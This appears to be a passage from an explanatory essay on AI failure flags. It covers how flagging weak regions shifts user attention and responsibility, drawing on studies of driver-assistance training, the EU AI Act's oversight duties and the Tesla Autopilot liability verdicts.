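*f* × (*c* − *u*) > (1 − *f*) × (*u* − *v*)

Here *f* is the share of all AI errors that are flagged, *c* is the chance of catching a flagged error, *u* is the chance of catching an error when the system has no flags, and *v* is the chance of catching an unflagged error when the system has flags. The left side is the gain and the right side is the loss.

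When the failure region is rare, *f* can be very small. In the version of the example where the region holds only 15 cases, the AI makes about 52 errors and the software flags seven of them. At the same rates, the user catches about three more of the flagged errors and about seven fewer of the other 45, so the flags leave her worse off even though they work as designed. A rational user would relax very little, because the error rate in unflagged cases is only slightly lower than the overall rate. But she would have to know how little the flag covers, and a fog warning doesn't usually list the other ways the AI can fail.

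Seeing no flag can also help the user. The AI is right in 787 of the 831 unflagged cases, and a user who distrusts it will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. If she does this in 1% of those cases instead of 2%, she keeps about eight more right answers, which would offset the seven errors she no longer catches. Cabrera and colleagues saw a benefit of this kind in one of their tasks.

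### Marking safe answers too

As a remedy, a developer could adapt Pennycook and colleagues' "TRUE" stamps by flagging cases where tests have shown the AI to be weak, marking cases where tests have shown it to be strong, and leaving untested cases blank. Suppose that 500 of the 831 unflagged cases belong to subjects where the AI is wrong only 2% of the time. Those 500 cases, which would be marked as reliable, would contain ten of the 44 unflagged errors. The other 34 errors would be among the 331 blank cases. That is an error rate of about 10%, the same as the AI's average, so a blank would give users no reason to be less careful than usual.

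Ten errors would still carry a reassuring mark, though far fewer than if the developer endorsed every unflagged answer. The mark must also be accurate, which is harder for individual statements than for whole subjects. *HoT* (2025), which highlights facts in a language model's answers, warns that highlights could fool users into accepting wrong answers. When a second model rated the highlights, it gave high confidence to 79% of those in correct answers and 73% of those in incorrect ones. Showing high confidence in strong colours would therefore have reassured readers almost as often in wrong answers as in right ones. Low ratings were more informative, since the model gave them to 6% of highlights in correct answers and 14% in incorrect ones.

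People seem to like having every phrase of an answer marked. Participants in *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) preferred and trusted a design that colour-coded each phrase by how factual it was likely to be, and found it easier to check than plain text. Marks can also be simple, since Agarwal and colleagues found that three signals, in effect red, yellow and green, worked about as well as exact probabilities when people made all the decisions.

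### Does attention move or disappear?

Defenders of flags can reply that users are supposed to check unflagged cases less, because this frees their attention for the doubtful ones. The argument is strong for a busy user. In the earlier example, a user who checks 60 flagged cases, with an 80% chance of catching the error in any case that has one, finds 16 errors. If she has time for only 60 checks and picks cases at random, she finds only about five. By checking the flagged cases, she misses any errors she might have found elsewhere, but she finds far more in total.

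Even a user with time to spare may be right not to check unflagged answers. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error wastes 90 minutes. Without flags, if 10% of answers are wrong, checking one saves about seven minutes on average (0.10 × 0.8 × 90), more than the check takes. With flags, if only 5.3% of unflagged answers are wrong, checking one of them saves less than four minutes, so the check isn't worthwhile.

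There is some evidence that people move their attention in this way. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes a shopping task in which almost half of the people using a language model made a wrong decision on a question that the model found difficult. Most had asked it only once. In a second experiment, colour-coding the model's responses by confidence made people much more likely to look for more information about the low-confidence ones, and their accuracy rose. The colours helped by marking answers that deserved doubt, so the experiment doesn't show how people would handle errors that the colours missed.

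In Agarwal and colleagues' best design, the AI alone decided the cases where it was confident, and people handled the rest. They estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, this design would leave far fewer cases to people and would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. As models improve, users may therefore lose less when they stop checking confident answers, at least on tasks where the AI's confidence is justified.

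Users who check unflagged cases less may be shifting their attention to flagged cases, or they may be checking less overall. Counting the errors they catch in flagged cases can't distinguish the two, because they could do well on those cases either way. An experiment would need to record how long people spend checking every case, and compare how many unflagged errors they catch with how many of the same errors people without flags catch. If users are shifting their attention, the time they no longer spend on unflagged cases should go to flagged ones. If their total checking time falls, they have used the flags as a reason to do less.

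Varying the workload would also help show why users don't check unflagged answers. Scarce attention can explain this in a hurried user, but not in one with an hour to spare. If that user thinks the software has checked everything, telling her that the flag covers only tax law should get her to check the rest again, but it won't if she has simply lost the habit.

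## Who is responsible for recognising a failure

When a flag covers only tax law, someone still has to catch the AI's errors about property law. Calling the user responsible for those errors can mean that it is her job to look for them, that her actions affected whether they were caught, that she feels she had control over them, or that a court can make her pay for the damage.

A person can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the example of a driver in fog or darkness who depends almost entirely on the car's sensors. It is still her job to supervise the car, and a court may blame her for a crash, but she contributes little to what happens.

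### The assigned task

Whether a flag changes who is responsible for recognising failures depends on what users are told to do with it. Suppose two hospitals use the same software, which flags the kinds of scan it often misreads. One hospital tells its radiologists to review every scan, so they are still responsible for recognising all the software's failures, even if they look less carefully at scans without a flag. The other tells its radiologists to review only the flagged scans, so it relies on the software to recognise failures, and nobody is responsible for finding the ones the software misses.

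Under the maker's instructions, the driver is responsible for recognising a failure. Even when a car steers and controls its own speed, the driver still has to watch the road the whole time, with or without a fog alert.

### Measuring the user's own contribution

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure how much a user contributes. It depends on how well someone could predict her action from the system's signal alone. The more closely she follows the signal, the smaller her own contribution:

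*R* = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

Here *X* is the user's action and *Y* is the system's signal. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of her action, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each of her possible actions. It measures in bits how uncertain an observer would be about what she will do. *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the signal.

Suppose an AI flags half of its answers, and a user checks half of the answers overall. An observer who can't see the flags has an even chance of guessing whether she will check a given answer, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. If she checks 90% of flagged answers and 10% of the others, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Her share is therefore 47%. The table shows how it changes as she follows the flags more closely:

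| Flagged answers she checks | Unflagged answers she checks | Her share of the decision to check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 88% |
| 90% | 10% | 47% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The user in the last row may be doing exactly what the developer wants, but the software determines what she checks. A flag therefore moves this kind of responsibility to the interface, at least for users who follow it.

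A high share doesn't mean that someone is doing well, since the user in the first row might be deciding by coin toss. The result also depends on which action *X* stands for. A flag may determine whether a user checks an answer about tax, but her conclusion after reading the tax rules is still largely her own.

Douer and Meyer's model also assumes that people's behaviour stays the same over time. If users forget their onboarding or tire of alerts, researchers would have to repeat the calculation as their behaviour changed. The formula is undefined for a user who has stopped checking anything, because *H*(*X*) is zero.

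### How responsible people feel

In their 2019 paper, Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played quality inspectors in a factory and judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. Much like a flag, a light showed red if the system classified the item as defective and green if it didn't.

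Half of the students had an easy version of the task, and half had a hard one. Everyone worked with both an accurate system and a less accurate one. The accurate system showed red for 87% of defective items and 13% of good ones, while the other showed red for 69% and 31%. The table compares the share an ideal user would have had with the share that Douer and Meyer measured. It also shows how much the students felt they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

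| Task | System | Ideal share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students contributed less when the system was better, and felt that they contributed less. But those with the hard task and the accurate system still contributed far more than they should have. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and always follow the light, so their extra involvement mostly added errors.

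Across the two tasks and systems, how much people felt they had contributed closely followed their measured contribution. But this feeling seemed to depend more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had done. If the same is true of failure flags, users who overestimate what the flags cover may also feel that less depends on them.

These scores came from questions about contribution, such as whether the student could have done as well without the system, and not about duty or blame. A separate question about whether a person using the system remains responsible for the classification came closer. Agreement averaged 5.9 out of 7 for the less accurate system. For the accurate one, it fell to 5.0 among students with the easy task and 4.3 among those with the hard task. The students had the same job with both systems, so greater accuracy was enough to make the person seem less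 responsible.

A second experiment changed the system's threshold. Thirty students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling items apart, but one showed red for 65% of good items as well as nearly all defective ones, and only about half of its red lights were right. The students' measured share was 85% with this system and 43% with the other, and they felt they had contributed more with this one (4.2 compared with 2.3). A developer who sets a loose threshold therefore leaves much of the job to users, including users who aren't good at it.

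The students learned after every item whether they were right. People who use AI at work often don't get this feedback, so they may judge their own contribution less accurately.

### Teaching the job instead of the weaknesses

If good signals make people feel less responsible, developers could respond by teaching users what they are responsible for. *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022) compared this with the usual approach of teaching them the system's weaknesses. The paper covered two advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

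*Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023) describes the experiment, in which 62 people each watched one of two eight-minute videos. One listed 20 situations in which the cruise control may not work and 21 in which lane keeping may not. The other covered only two situations and showed each twice, first with a driver who looks at her phone and crashes, then with the same driver watching the road and stepping in.

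Participants watched dashcam clips before and after the video, and again about five weeks later, and described what they would do if they were using the two systems. People shown a list of 41 weaknesses did not clearly differ from those shown two examples and a reminder to pay attention, either in how well they told situations that needed a driver from those that didn't or in how well they knew the systems' limitations. Straight after the video, people who had seen the long list were more inclined to take over whether or not they needed to, but this difference had gone by the later test.

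The list also had an unwelcome effect on two people, who said that knowing where the systems fail would make them more comfortable doing other things in all other situations. One compared such situations to a "green light". Users may draw the same inference from the absence of a flag. Two people are too few to show that lists of weaknesses generally have this effect.

In a later experiment, 40 people drove in a simulator while a tablet offered them a distracting task. Thirteen had seen a video about limitations, 13 had seen one about the driver's role, and 14 had seen neither. Every car had a monitor that showed a warning when the driver looked away for three seconds and beeped after four. In eight situations, the car had to slow down to avoid a collision, and in half of these it could not brake hard enough without the driver.

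Before any sign of trouble, drivers with role training took 65% fewer long glances (at least three seconds) at the tablet than drivers who had learned about limitations, and 75% fewer than untrained drivers. Drivers with role training also took over earlier than those who had learned about limitations.

It is less clear whether drivers with role training took over earlier than untrained drivers. According to DeGuzman's thesis, they did, but the abstract of the published article, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), reports only that both groups took over faster than drivers who had learned about limitations. If that is right, learning about limitations may have slowed drivers down.

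The thesis reports no clear effect of training on whether drivers took over or how close they came to the vehicle ahead. The groups were small, and everyone drove soon after the training. The original role video also showed crashes, and the simulator study used a modified version of it, so the crashes may have done more to make drivers careful than the statement of their role. Zhang and colleagues added the driver's role to their video and found no clear benefit for drivers' decisions.

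A car can also remind drivers of their role during the trip. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, tested this with 37 employees of a German road research institute, who watched videos of the displays for seven systems. For one group, the systems had descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode", and most showed a short reminder when they came on, such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw names like "Pilot Cruise" and no reminders.

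The group given both different names and reminders was right about the driver's role 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the other group. They were not clearly better at saying which activities, such as watching a film, each system allowed. Nobody drove in the experiment, and because the names and reminders changed together, we can't separate their effects.

None of these studies tested failure flags, but they suggest that drivers who see the flag "This system is unreliable in fog" also need to know who is watching for other problems. A developer could add "This alert covers fog only. You must watch for other problems." The full wording probably belongs in onboarding, with an occasional reminder, because drivers who saw it with every alert would soon stop reading it.

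### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems or put their name on them, and deployers, which use the systems at work. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed these rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The main duties are now:

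| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy among staff (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Now |
| Supply instructions for use (Article 13) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Design the system for human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Assign oversight to trained people (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |

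The later date is for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the system's accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that knows of a failure region must therefore usually disclose it. But the instructions go to the deployer, such as a bank, and may never reach the employee who sees the AI's advice.

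Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the design of the system, including its interface. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The provider can build in measures for this, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. A failure flag is one possible measure, but the Act doesn't require one. A flag could work against the article's aims if users take its absence to mean that an answer is safe.

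For high-risk systems, the Act will require providers to supply written information and a design that supports human oversight. Article 26 will require deployers to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act leaves providers and deployers to decide how much to rely on onboarding and how much on flags.

The duty that already covers all AI systems has become weaker. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The new text only requires them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, and explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of it. An employer might therefore comply by running a course, even if staff have forgotten most of it six months later.

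One amendment explicitly requires the original provider of an AI system to disclose known limitations and failure modes to any company that turns the system into a high-risk one. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may make this change. The amendment does not give the information directly to users.

The Act covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. But the Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle safety law, so Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't apply to them directly. Article 4 covers staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, not its customers. Someone who drives her own car or uses a chatbot at home therefore has no right to onboarding or flags under these articles.

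### When a warning doesn't settle the blame

Carmakers have argued in American courts that drivers who ignore instructions to pay attention are to blame for their crashes. A case against Tesla tested that argument. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

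In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had admitted that he was wrong to let his phone distract him, while Tesla said its technology had nothing to do with the crash (Fortune, 2025).

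Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was solely to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

The dispute was partly about a known limit of Autopilot. The news story *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict* reports that the plaintiffs argued Tesla had designed Autopilot only for controlled-access highways but had chosen not to stop drivers from using it elsewhere. Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case* adds that the jury found Tesla's warnings inadequate. Most of the blame fell on McGee because Tesla had told drivers to stay in charge, but the company was still held partly responsible.

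Another jury had sided with Tesla in an earlier trial over a fatal crash. InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash* says the verdict appeared to support the view that drivers are ultimately responsible. However, the jury was deciding whether the car had a manufacturing defect, and Tesla said it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on, so the verdict offers little evidence about warnings.

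Neither case shows how a court would treat a failure flag. A record that a flag appeared could help the maker by showing that the driver knew of the danger in time. It could also help an injured person by showing that the maker knew of the failure region and could detect it. If the flag failed to appear in fog, the maker would find it harder to argue that the driver should have recognised the danger without help. Douer and Meyer's measure couldn't settle such a dispute, because it describes a user's average contribution over many situations, not who caused a particular crash.

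### Who should watch for the rest

A maker that knows of a failure region has strong reasons to signal it. The maker can learn from the records of thousands of users, while one driver may meet the problem only once. Zhang and colleagues' simulator results show that training doesn't reliably make up for this lack of experience. The person who gets hurt may also be a pedestrian or a patient, who has had no onboarding and can't see the flag.

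The objection is that flags can leave users in charge in name only. Douer and Meyer cite the example of a weapons operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on. The operator approves every shot but has no information beyond the light. A user who checks only flagged answers is in a similar position. If she has become less watchful where no flag appears, she may be blamed for an error that she learned from the interface not to look for.

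This objection is weaker when users couldn't have recognised the failure anyway. Flags based on Behzad and colleagues' huge decision tree, for example, would take little away from the user. But a driver can see fog, and may stop looking out for it once the car flags it. Even then, leaving out a flag that works would expose people to a danger the maker knows about, just to keep the driver alert.

An explicit division of work would be better. The maker could state which conditions a flag covers and how often it misses them, and accept responsibility for those misses. The user would be responsible for responding when a flag appears. At work, the employer could give someone time to check a sample of unflagged answers. In the worked example, a sample of 100 would contain about five errors. Checking it wouldn't catch most of the 44, but it would show roughly how many errors the flags were missing.

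A driver has no colleague to check the unflagged cases for her. If a car can detect that it is outside the conditions it was designed for, the maker could stop the automation from switching on there. The driver would then know that she had to drive. For failures that the car can't detect, she would still depend on her own attention and whatever she remembered from onboarding.
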